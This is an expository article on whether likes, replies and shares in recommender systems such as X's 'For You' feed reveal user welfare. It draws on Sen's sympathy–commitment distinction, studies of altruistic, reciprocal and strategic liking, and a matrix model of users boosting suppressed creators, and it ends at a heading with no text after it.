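# Inferring user welfare from engagement signals in recommender systems

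## How a recommender reads a like, and what the like may mean

Recommender systems choose and order what people see on social media, video and music services, news sites and online shops. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that these systems, unlike search engines, often work without a query from the user. Without a query, designers rely mostly on behaviour. An engagement signal is a recorded action on an item, such as a click, a like, a share, a comment or time spent watching. A large platform collects these signals continuously from all its users.

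People press like for several reasons, however. They may want to support a friend who posted a photograph, or help a little-known creator's video reach a larger audience. Such altruistic engagement, meant mainly to benefit someone else, is poor evidence that the person wants more of the same. It is also poor evidence about user welfare, meaning how well or badly off the feed leaves the person. Logs don't record user welfare, so researchers have to choose a measure to stand for it, and their conclusions depend a good deal on which one they choose.

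### From action to ranking

X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed, which makes it a convenient example. According to the description that X (2026) released with the code, each request for a feed begins with the viewer's recent history: what they liked, replied to and shared, and whom they follow. The system gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the viewer follows and some from a search across the whole platform for posts that resemble that history. It drops duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked authors. A model then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this viewer will take each of a list of actions. The list includes liking, replying, reposting, clicking and following the author, and also muting, blocking and reporting. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total. For a user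 u and an item i:

score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, i)

Here a runs over the possible actions, P(a | u, i) is the predicted probability that user u takes action a on item i, and wₐ is the weight of that action, positive for a like and negative for a block. The recommender tries to maximise this sum, which is called the ranking objective. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the...* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes this design as usual on large platforms, although many companies also add survey-based quality signals and policy classifier scores to the sum.

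X released another version of its code in August 2026, and an unofficial walk-through, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, lists some of the weights. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20 and a report −234. These weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one particular viewer will take each action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. Some readers therefore made a mistake when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Suppose (the probabilities are invented) that a viewer has a 20% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The like then adds 0.10 to the score, the reply adds 0.05 and the report subtracts about 0.02. The like's weight is by far the smallest in magnitude of the three, but it still supplies most of the score because likes are much more common than replies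 or reports. The system then adjusts the sum, for example by reducing the score for repeated posts by one author and multiplying it by 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow.

The company sets the weights and changes them over time. According to an interpretation relayed by CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University, Twitter in 2023 counted a like as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets, so a predicted reply weighed 54 times as much as a predicted like. By August 2026, it weighed ten times as much. Replies are unlikely to have become five times less good for people over that period.

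A like is both one of the outcomes the model predicts and part of the history it uses to predict everything else. If someone likes a cousin's holiday pictures out of kindness, that like will be in their record the next time they open the app. Most recommenders also rely on some form of collaborative filtering, which means predicting one person's interests from the behaviour of people with similar records, so that like also shifts the predictions for strangers who resemble that user.

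### From choice to welfare

On its own, the formula only predicts behaviour, perhaps very accurately. It becomes a claim about welfare when somebody adds that a higher score means a better post for the viewer. This step relies on the economic concept of revealed preference, meaning a preference inferred from what a person does. A stated preference, by contrast, is one the person reports when asked.

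The economist Amartya Sen attacked this premise in *Rational Fools* (1977). In the theory he criticised, an observer sees a person choose x over y, declares that the person prefers x, and gives x a higher number, called its utility. Sen observed that under these definitions anybody whose choices are consistent will appear to be maximising their own utility, whether they are an egoist, a "raving altruist" or a class-conscious militant. The theory cannot represent a person choosing something for another's sake and being worse off for it. Sen thought that a choice may be a compromise among many considerations, of which personal welfare is only one.

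Inferring what people prefer from what they choose is less reliable for a feed than for a shop. A shopper who takes the apples and leaves the pears has chosen between apples and pears. A person who likes a post has already seen it and chose only between liking it and scrolling on, so the like doesn't show whether they would rather have seen that post than another one further down. Ranking posts by welfare based on likes requires assuming that a like reflects what the post was worth to the viewer, that similar posts will be worth as much, and that getting such posts leaves the viewer better off.

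Altruism undermines the first of these assumptions, and a simple rule shows how. Suppose that a person likes a post when

v + αb > c

where v is the value of the post to the viewer, b is the benefit of the like to the author, α is the viewer's concern for the author, and c is the effort of pressing the button. The rule is crude, but it captures the main point, which is that the platform observes only whether the total passes the threshold. Let c be 1. A viewer who enjoys the post (v = 2) and cares nothing for the author presses like. So does a viewer who is nearly indifferent to the post (v = 0.2) but has some concern for the author (α = 0.5, b = 3), since 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7. A third viewer with the same concern who would rather not have seen the post at all (v = −0.4) also presses like, with a total of 1.1. The log holds three identical entries.

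Rearranging the rule shows that a like implies v > c − αb. For a stranger's post, α is close to zero, so a like shows that the post was worth more to the viewer than the effort of liking it. As the viewer's concern for the author rises, this lower bound on v falls. Once αb is larger than c, the bound is negative, and the viewer may have liked a post they would have preferred to miss. The rule also implies that a missing like can be informative. If someone likes nearly everything their sister posts but doesn't like one post, that post probably did very little for them.

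Collecting more likes does not correct the error introduced by goodwill towards an author. Symmetric errors tend to average out, but goodwill only adds likes, and it adds the most for friends and for creators with devoted followings. Even symmetric noise can be harmful. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) models a recommender that gets a noisy signal of whether a consumer has majority or minority tastes. In this model, symmetric noise makes the market more concentrated than it would be with full information and makes consumer welfare more unequal. Other kinds of noise can increase or decrease concentration, so the result does not transfer directly to the one-sided error that altruistic likes produce.

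### A friend's post and a hobby video

In an invented example of how the ranking can go wrong, a platform shows a friend's post and a hobby video, each to 100 people, then asks those who pressed like whether they want more posts of that kind.

| | Likes per 100 views | Likers who want more like it | Share of likers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's post | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Hobby video | 15 | 12 | 80% |

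The friend's post ranks first by a wide margin on likes, but the hobby video ranks first on how many people want more, 12 to 10. The measure of welfare here is a stated preference, which is open to its own objections.

Changing the weight on likes would not correct the ranking, because it would multiply both items' scores by the same factor. With X's weight of 0.5, the friend's post scores 0.20 and the video scores 0.075. To rank the video first, the recommender would need to discount each predicted like by the chance that it reflects a wish for more, which gives 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 for the friend's post and 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12 for the video. Those chances have to be estimated from something other than the record of likes.

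The example leaves out people who want more but don't press anything. If five such people saw the friend's post and none saw the video, the totals of people wanting more would be 15 for the post and 12 for the video, and the post would deserve its place. A recommender that learns only from likes cannot distinguish this case from the original example.

X's current formula gives extra weight to replies between friends. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that when two people follow each other, a predicted reply to an original post gets a bonus of 15 on top of the usual weight of 5, so it counts four times as much. These replies probably include the most courtesies, such as congratulations and condolences, but probably also the most valuable conversation, so the bonus is not obviously a mistake. Studies of people's motives have examined how much of the engagement between friends is altruistic.

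### Sympathy and commitment

The friend in the example presumably gained something from those 40 likes, and some of the people who gave them may have gained too. Whether an altruistic like counts towards the liker's own welfare depends on a distinction Sen drew later in the same essay. In sympathy, concern for others directly affects one's own welfare. In commitment, a person acts for others even though it does not make that person better off. Sen gave the example of knowing that others are being tortured. If the knowledge makes you sick, that is sympathy. If it leaves you feeling no worse but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, that is commitment. Sen wrote that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare", in a passage that *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) reproduces.

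There is some dispute about what separates commitment from sympathy. Sen first defined commitment as choosing an act that one believes will bring less personal welfare than an available alternative. He then widened it to include acts that happen to be best for the person, provided that this is not why they chose them. The test is whether they would have done the same had they expected to come off less well. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, concludes that motive separates the two concepts, and that a committed act may leave the person better off, worse off or no different.

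In terms of the rule above, a sympathetic liker's own welfare includes αb, so the net gain from the post and the like together is v + αb − c. For a committed liker, αb is a reason to act but is not part of their welfare, so the net gain is only v − c. The nearly indifferent viewer from before, with v = 0.2, αb = 1.5 and c = 1, gains 0.7 if the motive is sympathy and loses 0.8 if it is commitment. A committed liker who also enjoyed the post, with v = 2 and the same c, would gain 1, which illustrates Peacock's point that the motive alone does not determine the outcome.

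A platform would therefore be partly right to count a sympathetic like as a benefit to the liker, but the benefit comes from the friend's good fortune rather than the subject of the post. If I like a friend's marathon photograph because I am happy for her, a stream of strangers' marathon photographs won't benefit me. Peacock adds that sympathy need not involve any action, since being aware that the other person is doing well can be enough. This is a reasonable argument for showing people news of their friends, but a weaker one for measuring the value of that news in likes, because a friend who is pleased but doesn't press like also benefits.

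A committed like, such as one for a colleague's fundraising appeal or a post by the liker's union, is not evidence that the liker is better or worse off. It still records something the person cares about, and the author may benefit a great deal, so a platform might sensibly count it as a benefit to the author. Adding up welfare across all users then involves an awkward choice between counting the author's gain once and counting it again in the welfare of every sympathetic liker.

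A platform cannot tell from the log which kind of like a person gave. Sen thought that evidence for commitment would have to include "introspection and discussion" and not just observed choices, which for a platform means asking people.

### Whose standard of welfare?

The right question to ask users depends on what welfare is, and philosophers have long disagreed about that. On one account, a person is well off when their preferences are satisfied. On a second, welfare depends on how pleasant or unpleasant the person's life feels to them. On a third, it depends on their considered judgement, meaning what they would endorse as good for them after informed reflection. These accounts can have different implications for the same post. Someone who scrolls dutifully through a cousin's baby pictures may be bored at the time, but may also be satisfying a preference to be supportive and may judge,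 looking back over the year, that keeping up with the cousin was worth it.

Stray and colleagues treat usefulness, control and well-being as separate values for much the same reason, and they give a harder case. Suppose a system can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and research indicates that dieting videos lead to bad outcomes for such people. If the user asks for dieting videos, the recommender can't both satisfy that preference and protect the user's well-being.

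Engagement also diverges from welfare for reasons unrelated to altruism. People give in to temptation and watch things they would rather have skipped, a problem that has its own formal models. They also respond in anger, and Lazar and colleagues note that many who lament the heated tone of online discussion still engage with posts that provoke outrage. They protect their reputations by liking what they want to be seen liking and avoiding what would embarrass them. Some use the buttons to steer their own feed, which worked on Twitter in 2023 because, as the Knight First Amendment Institute observed, predicted negative feedback had a high weight in the formula.

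Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, object to the usual justification of recommenders, which is that they benefit users by estimating their preferences and recommending items that satisfy them. This justification needs a coherent account of how choices relate to preferences and how preferences relate to welfare. Khosrowi and Beck argue that recommender researchers have no such account and instead appeal vaguely to economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They therefore question whether recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare. Altruistic likes illustrate their concern about both relations. Such a like may not reflect a preference for the post, and if it reflects a preference to help the post's author, satisfying that preference may not benefit the liker.

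Engagement data seems to contain some information about what serves people, since almost everyone would take a ranked feed over a random selection of posts. Even Lazar and colleagues, who criticize current recommenders, accept that a purely chronological feed can become unmanageable as the number of followed accounts grows. But this doesn't settle the disagreement about whether the friend's post or the hobby video should come first, because both would probably beat a random post.

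A defender of recommenders has a better reply, which is to give up only revealed preference. Lazar and colleagues contrast it with considered preferences, the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. The defender can adopt considered preferences as the standard and treat likes as fallible evidence of them, to be checked against other kinds of evidence. Khosrowi and Beck might not object, since they call for a research programme to put recommenders on coherent foundations.

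Considered preferences work well as a measure of welfare in cases of temptation and anger, where a person who had time to reflect would often choose differently. They work less well for altruism, because a fully informed person with perfect self-control may still like a friend's dull post to support them, and may be right to do so. To measure that person's welfare, a defender of considered preferences has to narrow them to what the person wants from the feed for their own sake, which means asking people what they want to see separately from whom they want to support.

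## Studies of why people like and share posts

Most research on why people like posts relies on asking them. A general question such as "why do you like things on Facebook?" tends to elicit what people think they usually do, and few people remember why they liked a particular post days earlier. Levordashka, Utz and Ambros, in *What's in a Like?* (2016), partly addressed this problem by having people look through posts they had recently liked on Facebook and report their motives for each one. They then examined how the motives varied with the post's content, the liker's relationship with the author, and the liker's personality. This design is well suited to studying altruistic likes because it ties each motive to a specific post and author, which a platform also has on record. A platform could use such answers to estimate how likely it is that a like on a sister's photograph reflects a wish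 for more such photographs.

Sumner, Ruge-Jones and Alcorn (2018), in *A Functional Approach to the Facebook Like Button*, also asked people about their most recent likes, as well as their general reasons for liking. Some likes expressed a view of the content, and others something about the relationship with the author. Participants also listed buttons they wished Facebook offered, including Sympathy, Congratulations, Agree, Funny and Got It. Those who wanted a Congratulations button had presumably been using like to congratulate people, and a like that congratulates a colleague on a promotion is weak evidence that the user wants to read about promotions.

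Lee, Hansen and Lee (2016) found that enjoyment and interpersonal relationships were the most salient reasons for clicking like. People with higher self-esteem and more emotional stability clicked to express enjoyment, while those with lower self-esteem and less stability clicked to please others. If this is right, likes are better evidence of taste for some users than for others, and a recommender that treats all likes the same will probably serve users who click to please others less well.

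### Friends, acquaintances and repayment

Stsiampkouskaya, Joinson and Piwek (2023), in *To Like or Not to Like?*, ran an experiment on how people's relationship with a post's author affects whether they like the post. They randomly assigned 201 participants from six mainly English-speaking countries, 71% of them women, to four groups. In a questionnaire that simulated Instagram, either a close friend or an acquaintance did or did not give the participant a like. The participant then chose whether to like that person's content.

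*Relationships matter more than emotion when it comes to likes on Instagram*, from the University of Bath, reports that participants liked close friends' posts whether or not those friends had liked theirs. They liked an acquaintance's post if the acquaintance had liked theirs, and otherwise tended to ignore it. Excitement at receiving a like seemed to explain some of the willingness to return it, but only in a statistical model that left out closeness. Stsiampkouskaya describes likes between good friends as "social grooming", behaviour that maintains relationships. *The Role of Guanxi and Positive Emotions*, a study of the Chinese app WeChat, similarly describes likes as a way to strengthen relationships by showing support.

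Repaying an acquaintance is not altruism, but it has much the same effect on the data. The rule that a person likes a post when v + αb > c has no place for it, so the rule needs another term. Let r be whatever the liker gains personally from pressing the button, apart from enjoying the post. It might be the relief of returning a favour, the prospect of a like in return, the avoidance of a quarrel or a better reputation. A person then likes a post when

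v + αb + r > c

and a like implies only that v > c − αb − r. With c = 1 and r = 1.2, someone who has no concern for the author at all (α = 0) will like a post they would slightly prefer to have missed (v = −0.1). As evidence about the post, that like is as weak as one given out of kindness. The difference lies in who benefits. The gain r is part of the liker's own welfare, whereas αb is part of it only if the motive is sympathy and not commitment, in Sen's terms.

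A platform has a better chance of detecting likes given in return for earlier likes than likes given out of kindness, because it knows who liked whom first. It could, for example, give less weight to a like when the recipient has recently liked one of that user's posts. But this would also reduce the weight of likes between acquaintances who like each other's posts because they share a hobby, so the platform would need to check the adjustment against what users say they want.

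Teenagers describe more mixed motives. Rides, Pote and Watling (2024), in *Adolescents' perceptions of using likes, comments, and other reactions*, held five focus groups in 2022 with 34 pupils aged 11 to 15 at a UK school. One 14-year-old said that when a friend tags them in something they don't enjoy, they respond with a laughing emoji to avoid hurting the friend's feelings, which is both polite and altruistic. A 13-year-old described telling others in comments that they are pretty "out of fear", which is polite but not altruistic. The younger pupils felt less of this pressure, and two 12-year-olds said they wouldn't like a post they disagreed with or that was about someone, even if the person who posted it expected them to.

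The pupils' accounts of reciprocity only partly match the Instagram experiment. They expected friends to return their likes, but they avoided deliberately returning likes themselves, and one thought that visiting someone's account right after receiving a like would seem "stalkerish". Pupils also withheld likes on purpose. A 15-year-old said that a friend who stops liking and commenting during an argument is doing it to get back at them. So if someone who likes nearly all of a friend's posts skips one, the post may have been dull or the two may have fallen out.

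### Generosity and the wish to look good

Hong, Chen and Li surveyed 421 Facebook users in the United States for a study that treated likes as gifts, and one of them described it for the Institute for Public Relations. They measured self-esteem, empathy, generosity towards other people, and public self-consciousness, meaning concern with how one appears to others. More generous people gave likes more often, and so did more self-conscious people. None of the four traits was significantly related to how often people received likes. If Facebook users reliably returned likes, generous people would probably have received more of them, though this would not show up if generosity were only weakly linked to giving likes.

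A survey of traits can show who gives many likes, but not why they liked a particular post. Generous people might give more likes because they have more friends on Facebook or spend more time there. In *To respond or not to respond*, Villoresi, Tobin and colleagues (2025) used an experiment to separate generosity from the wish to look good. They asked 389 US Facebook users to imagine seeing four posts by friends they occasionally interact with. The friends were excited about an award at work, having a great time at a party, exhausted and unproductive at work, or missing someone who had died the year before. The researchers also told participants whether to imagine wanting to support other people's well-being, and whether to imagine wanting to convey a desirable image of themselves. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to respond with a one-click reaction, such as a like.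 The average ratings across the four posts were as follows.

| | No wish to look good | Wish to look good |
|---|---|---|
| No wish to support others | 2.59 | 2.99 |
| Wish to support others | 3.15 | 3.00 |

The wish to support others raised the rating by 0.56 and the wish to look good raised it by 0.40 when each was the only motive. Having both motives produced no further increase. Villoresi and colleagues suggest that having both may have confused participants or made them ambivalent.

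The experiment shows that either motive can lead people to like a post, but not how common each motive is, because the motives came from the instructions. Participants told not to support others still reported doing so to a moderate extent (2.58 on a five-point scale), so the experiment may understate the effect of kindness.

Comments followed the same pattern as one-click reactions. The wish to support others raised the likelihood of commenting by 0.44 on its own, and the wish to look good raised it by 0.49. Platforms often give comments more weight than likes, as X does. Comments take more effort, but that effort may reflect concern for the friend, or for one's own image, as easily as interest in the post. Neither goal had a clear effect on private messages overall, although the wish to support others made people more likely to send one in response to bad news.

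### Likes that nobody else can see

What people like can depend on who will see it. *The social significance of the Facebook Like button* describes a 2013 classroom survey of 26 Finnish university students, which found that their Facebook audience affected what they liked. X later provided a much larger test when it made likes private on June 12, 2024. The person who posted can still see who liked the post, but other users cannot. This change should affect likes that people give or withhold because of what third parties might think, but not likes they give to please or repay the person who posted.

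In *When "Likers" Go Private*, Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) collected 154,122 posts by 1,068 accounts from the eight weeks before X made likes private and the four weeks after. They expected that fear of being seen had held back likes for some accounts more than others. The accounts they considered risky to like in public belonged to politicians, political influencers, people whom the Southern Poverty Law Center lists as extremists, and creators on OnlyFans, a site associated with sex work. The comparison group consisted of actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers. They used difference-in-differences to compare the change in likes between the two groups. This method assumes that likes in both groups would have followed parallel trends if X had kept likes public.

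After the change, likes on the risky accounts' posts rose by 1.0% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval −2.3% to 4.3%). Relative to reposts of the same accounts' posts, likes fell by 1.0% (interval −2.5% to 0.5%). The change did not directly affect reposts. These results rule out a large surge of likes from people who had been afraid to be seen liking the posts, but not a small one.

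Chuai and colleagues also asked 203 US users of X to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to like posts on various topics if their likes were public and if they were private. On controversial topics such as abortion, immigration and gun control, privacy raised the ratings by an average of 3.3 to 5.1 points. It made no clear difference for art or for charities working to end hunger.

Chuai and colleagues suggest two reasons why the modest rise in the survey did not show up on the platform. People often fail to act on their intentions, and a small number of very active or automated accounts may supply most of the likes. Many users may also not have known about the change, since 46.5% of respondents first learned of it from the survey. Chuai and colleagues note that people who had heard of it through news or posts reported similar increases in willingness, so ignorance is unlikely to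 be the whole explanation. But those responses are evidence of how people who knew would behave, and don't establish how many users knew in June 2024.

The result for hunger charities is especially relevant to altruism. If people liked posts about these charities mainly to appear generous to onlookers, they should be less willing to like them in private. Average willingness fell by only 0.4 points, with an interval from −2.8 to 2.0. This is some evidence that onlookers matter little here, although people may not want to admit in a survey that they are less charitable when nobody is watching. The study also can't test whether people want to look good to the post's author, who sees the like either way.

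### Sharing what one enjoys

In *Studying and Modeling the Connection between People's Preferences and Content Sharing*, Sharma and Cosley (2015) tested whether sharing is altruistic, using 87 pairs of Facebook friends. Both friends saw the same list of films, which an algorithm chose based on pages that one or both of them, and their friends, had liked. Each could rate films from 0.5 to 5 and recommend films to the other, but neither could see the other's choices. Sharma and Cosley treated a sender's high rating of a recommended film as a sign of individuation (the wish to express a distinct identity) and a match with the recipient's tastes as a sign of altruism.

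People mostly shared films they enjoyed. Senders gave an average rating of 4.18 to the films they shared and 3.70 to those they didn't. For the 171 shares that both friends rated, senders gave an average of 4.19 and recipients 3.88. The films' general quality doesn't explain the pattern, because shared and unshared films had similar ratings on IMDB. Sharma and Cosley also tried to predict which films people would share, a task where guessing would be right half the time. A model using only the sender's tastes and how often they shared was right 73% of the time, compared with 61% for a model using the recipient's tastes and the similarity between the two friends.

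Yet many participants said that they chose films to suit their friend. Sharma and Cosley reconcile the two findings with their preference-salience model, in which a person's own tastes determine which items they would consider sharing. Something then brings one of those items to mind, such as a conversation or having just watched it. The person considers whether it would suit the friend only after it comes to mind, so altruism filters items already selected by the person's own tastes.

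Ratings also varied with the list of films on offer. When the list reflected only the sender's tastes, senders rated the films they shared at 4.40 and recipients rated them at 3.67. When it reflected only the recipient's tastes, senders averaged 4.06 and recipients 4.28, a gap that was not statistically significant. Sharma and Cosley did not assign people to these groups at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Still, people seem able to choose well for a friend if the options suit the friend.

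This evidence limits how far altruism can explain engagement data. A film recommendation to a friend is fairly good evidence that the sender enjoyed the film, whereas a like on a friend's holiday photograph may be no evidence of enjoyment. But the findings don't show that people share for selfish reasons. Someone who loved a film may recommend it because they want a friend to enjoy it too, and their own enjoyment is the best guide they have to the friend's. Sharma and Cosley consider whether senders try to choose for the friend but fail because they don't know the friend's tastes well enough. They reject this explanation because senders' own preferences still predict what they share, but that would also be true of a well-meaning sender who assumes that friends have similar tastes.

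Even sharing does not always indicate enjoyment. One participant wanted friends to experience things they had really liked, but also wanted to help them avoid things they had hated. Such warnings are altruistic, but a recommender that counts all shares as positive will wrongly infer that the sender liked the item.

### Likes as instructions to the algorithm

People also press like to influence what they will see next. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas et al., 2024) distinguishes between naive and strategic users. A naive user responds to item i with the action a that gives the highest immediate payoff, U(i, a). A strategic user tries to maximise the expected total payoff over T recommendations, Σₜ U(iₜ, aₜ), given that each action may change the items that follow. For example, a strategic user might skip a song they enjoy if playing it would bring too many similar ones.

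Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 participants to test whether people behave this way. Half expected to receive personalised recommendations at the end of the study. The other half heard only that the researchers would use their behaviour to learn about people's music preferences. Everyone first listened as they normally would on a service like Spotify. Before a second session, each participant read one of three randomly assigned descriptions of how the algorithm learns. Participants told that it learned mainly from likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it learned mainly from listening time. The descriptions also affected how much listening time varied from song to song.

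Participants who expected recommendations also differed on almost every measure from those who did not. This makes it less likely that people were doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Altruism is an unlikely explanation too, since there was no friend to please and no obvious way for a like to help a musician.

Nearly half of the participants said afterwards that they steer recommendations on the platforms they use in daily life. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a survey in which nearly 60% of respondents said they actively curate their TikTok feeds. One respondent sometimes liked animal videos and comedy without enjoying them, to get away from darker material. Some of the UK pupils also said they used likes to see more of what they wanted. Other users engage with posts to change what other people see in their feeds.

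A steering like can be good evidence of what someone wants to see, even when it is poor evidence that they enjoyed the video. The person who likes an animal video to escape darker material does want more animal videos, at least for a while. The recommender's usual response, showing more of the same, is therefore correct even though the assumption that the person enjoyed the video is false. After an altruistic like, showing more of the same may also be wrong.

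Steering can also leave users worse off. In a mathematical model, Haupt and colleagues show that users with minority tastes may choose content typical of their group even when they don't like the item, and may avoid mainstream content they would enjoy. They do this so that the recommender won't mistake them for members of the majority. The model assumes that the platform and its users want the same thing, so the loss of welfare comes from how users have to communicate their tastes.

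Steering and altruism can also conflict. A user who knows that liking a friend's dull posts will bring more of them has a reason to stop, which amounts to a higher c in the rule for liking. Some of these users will keep supporting the friend and accept a worse feed, but others will withhold the like, so the log will contain fewer altruistic likes from the users who understand the system best.

### From friends' posts to strangers' videos

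Apart from X's counts of likes and the choices people made in the film and music experiments, this evidence consists of people's own accounts of their motives or of what they would do in an imagined situation. It is unclear whether these accounts are more likely to overstate or understate kind motives. People may claim kinder motives than they had, but they may also forget small kindnesses or attribute a like to enjoyment because that is what the button is supposed to mean.

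Much of the research on motives also concerns Facebook in the 2010s, when a typical like went to someone the liker knew. Feeds now show many more videos by strangers, and most viewers have little personal concern for them. Altruistic likes may therefore make up a smaller share of likes now, and likes meant to instruct the algorithm may make up a larger share. The Instagram experiment offers little guidance here, because a stranger with a million followers is neither a close friend nor an acquaintance who might return the like.

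Viewers can still come to care about creators they don't know personally. The pupils in the UK focus groups used YouTube most, followed by TikTok, and some gave likes to help influencers' pages grow. A 12-year-old who followed several creators liked their videos "even if I don't like the video", to support them. The sample was 34 pupils at one school, which is too narrow to show how common this is. The method that Levordashka and colleagues used on Facebook would work just as well on a video feed. Researchers could show people the last twenty videos they liked and ask, for each one, whether they had enjoyed it and whether they had been trying to help its creator.

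## Users who boost suppressed creators: TikTok and Goodreads

The 12-year-old who liked videos to support their creators acted alone, but users also do this in organised groups, usually because they believe a platform's algorithm hides certain people's posts. *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity* (Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) studied what TikTok users think the app's algorithm does. Some believed it suppressed marginalised groups, and they resisted individually and collectively. One tactic was to deliberately engage with posts they thought TikTok was suppressing, so that more people would see those posts.

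### The TikTok protest of May 2020

The best-known action took place on 19 May 2020, Malcolm X's birthday. Lex Scott, the founder of Black Lives Matter Utah, had called for it in a TikTok video on 7 May. According to KVIA's *TikTokers stand in solidarity with black creators to protest censorship*, the organisers asked allies to change their profile picture to a raised black fist, follow at least one new Black creator and unfollow someone who did not support the movement. Blavity's *Black TikTok users held a blackout to fight against censorship* also lists a request to like only content from Black creators. Dawson (2020), in *TikTok users protest the unfair censorship of Black creators*, describes this request as liking only content from people of colour for the day.

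A participant who followed these instructions gave the recommender misleading signals by liking some videos they would otherwise have scrolled past and withholding likes from others they enjoyed.

The extent of the suppression is unclear. Two weeks later, TikTok apologised after users complained that posts with the hashtags #BlackLivesMatter and #GeorgeFloyd showed zero views (Fortune, *TikTok apologizes after being accused of censoring black users*, 2020). TikTok may have hidden the videos or miscounted their views. In July, creators told McCluskey (*Black TikTok Creators Say Their Content Is Being Suppressed*, 2020) that TikTok was still removing their videos, muting them or hiding them from followers. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024), a survey of 627 UK users, found that marginalised users often feel censored for content that breaks no rules.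 The survey measures what users believe, but the paper also cites journalists who found biases in TikTok's automatic and human moderation.

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) describes a similar organised effort by book communities on TikTok, whose members deliberately engaged more with marginalised authors' content because they thought the algorithm failed to promote it.

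### How many people try to influence others' feeds

To find out whether such behaviour extends beyond activists, Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 US adults in May 2025 through Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. Twenty had interacted with something so that the platform would recommend it to other people, and twenty had avoided interacting with something so that others would see less of it. Eight had done both, so 32 had done at least one, but far more had tried to steer their own recommendations.

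Sixteen of the 20 who had boosted something described promoting sources they liked or morally supported, and six mentioned some form of charity. One wrote, "I just do this to support creators and help them grow". Another had liked, shared, saved and commented on a video by a woman who was raising money and had asked for help reaching more people.

The people who held back had more varied reasons. Eight wanted to protect others from content they considered harmful, such as a sensational news story that might be false. Seven mentioned politics, and one of them avoided political posts because engaging with politics seemed too dangerous. Two did not want others to know what they looked at. So not all of the 32 were acting altruistically. The answers also cover only whether people had ever done this, so they provide little evidence about what share of likes it accounts for. Only 57 of the 100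 believed that their interactions affect other people's recommendations, and the rest had no obvious reason to try to influence them.

### Three matrices of ratings

Fedorova and colleagues built a mathematical model in which boosting can improve recommendations for some users without making them worse for anyone, even though it adds likes from people who may not care for the posts. An earlier version of the work, *Altruistic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, called the behaviour "user altruism".

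The model has three matrices, each with a row for every user and a column for every item. The true matrix R* gives each user's personal interest in each item. The reported matrix R̃ gives how much each user engages with each item, through likes, comments, views and so on. If everyone engages according to their own interest, R̃ equals R*. The learned matrix R̂ is the recommender's approximation of R̃. The recommender shows each user the item with the highest learned rating in their row, and breaks ties in favour of the most popular item.

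The measure of user welfare is the total true rating of the items people get:

W = Σᵤ R*(u, top(u))

where top(u) is the item the recommender shows to user u. This counts only what viewers enjoy. Creators have no welfare of their own in the model, although they were the people the TikTok protesters set out to help.

R̂ is only an approximation because no platform can show every item to every user. Recommenders fill the gaps by assuming that a fairly small number of patterns of taste explains most ratings. A standard way to find such patterns is the singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum:

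R̃ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each term, v describes how strongly each item belongs to the pattern, u describes how strongly each user shares it, and the singular value σ is the pattern's overall size. The model's recommender keeps only the patterns whose singular values are above a threshold, τ. A high τ represents a recommender that can't do much exploration of what people like.

This simplifies a more realistic process called matrix completion, in which the recommender observes some of the ratings and looks for the lowest-rank matrix that fits them (roughly, the one with the fewest patterns). Fedorova and colleagues give an example with ten users and ten items in which two users each like only one item, which nobody else likes. If those two ratings are the only ones out of 100 that the recommender fails to observe, a matrix that gives both items a rating of zero for everyone fits the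 data perfectly. Two of the ten users then get poor recommendations. Other matrices fit equally well, so this outcome isn't inevitable.

### Why a minority's tastes disappear

Suppose that users fall into a majority and a minority, and that each group rates all of the other group's items zero. Suppose also that every majority pattern is larger than any minority pattern, and that τ lies between them. Theorem 3.1 of the paper states that, if everyone rates honestly, all majority users get their favourite item and all minority users get a popular item that they rate zero.

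The proof relies on the groups having no items in common, which means each pattern belongs entirely to one group. The recommender keeps all the majority's patterns and drops all the minority's, so R̂ reproduces the majority's ratings exactly and contains only zeros for minority users. Every item is therefore tied for minority users, and the tie-break gives them the most popular one.

In an invented example, ten users rate a popular item 3 and a niche item 0, while two users rate the niche item 3 and the popular item 0. Because each user likes only one item, the size of each pattern is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is √(10 × 3²) = 9.49 for the popular item and √(2 × 3²) = 4.24 for the niche item. If τ is 4.5, the recommender drops the niche pattern and shows all 12 users the popular item. Welfare is then 30, but it would be 36 if each user were shown the item they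 like.

One more genuine fan would have raised the niche pattern to 5.20, enough for the recommender to keep it. The groups' names can mislead, because the recommender selects patterns by their size, not the number of people. A hundred users who each gave a different item a 3 would produce a hundred patterns of size 3, and this recommender would drop all of them.

Nobody in this example wanted to hide the niche item, so the theorem explains how users could correctly notice that a platform rarely recommends certain creators even if its staff have no bias against them. It does not cover moderators who remove or mute videos, which is part of what Black creators complained about in 2020, and extra likes may not help a video that a moderator has taken down.

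### How false ratings can bring them back

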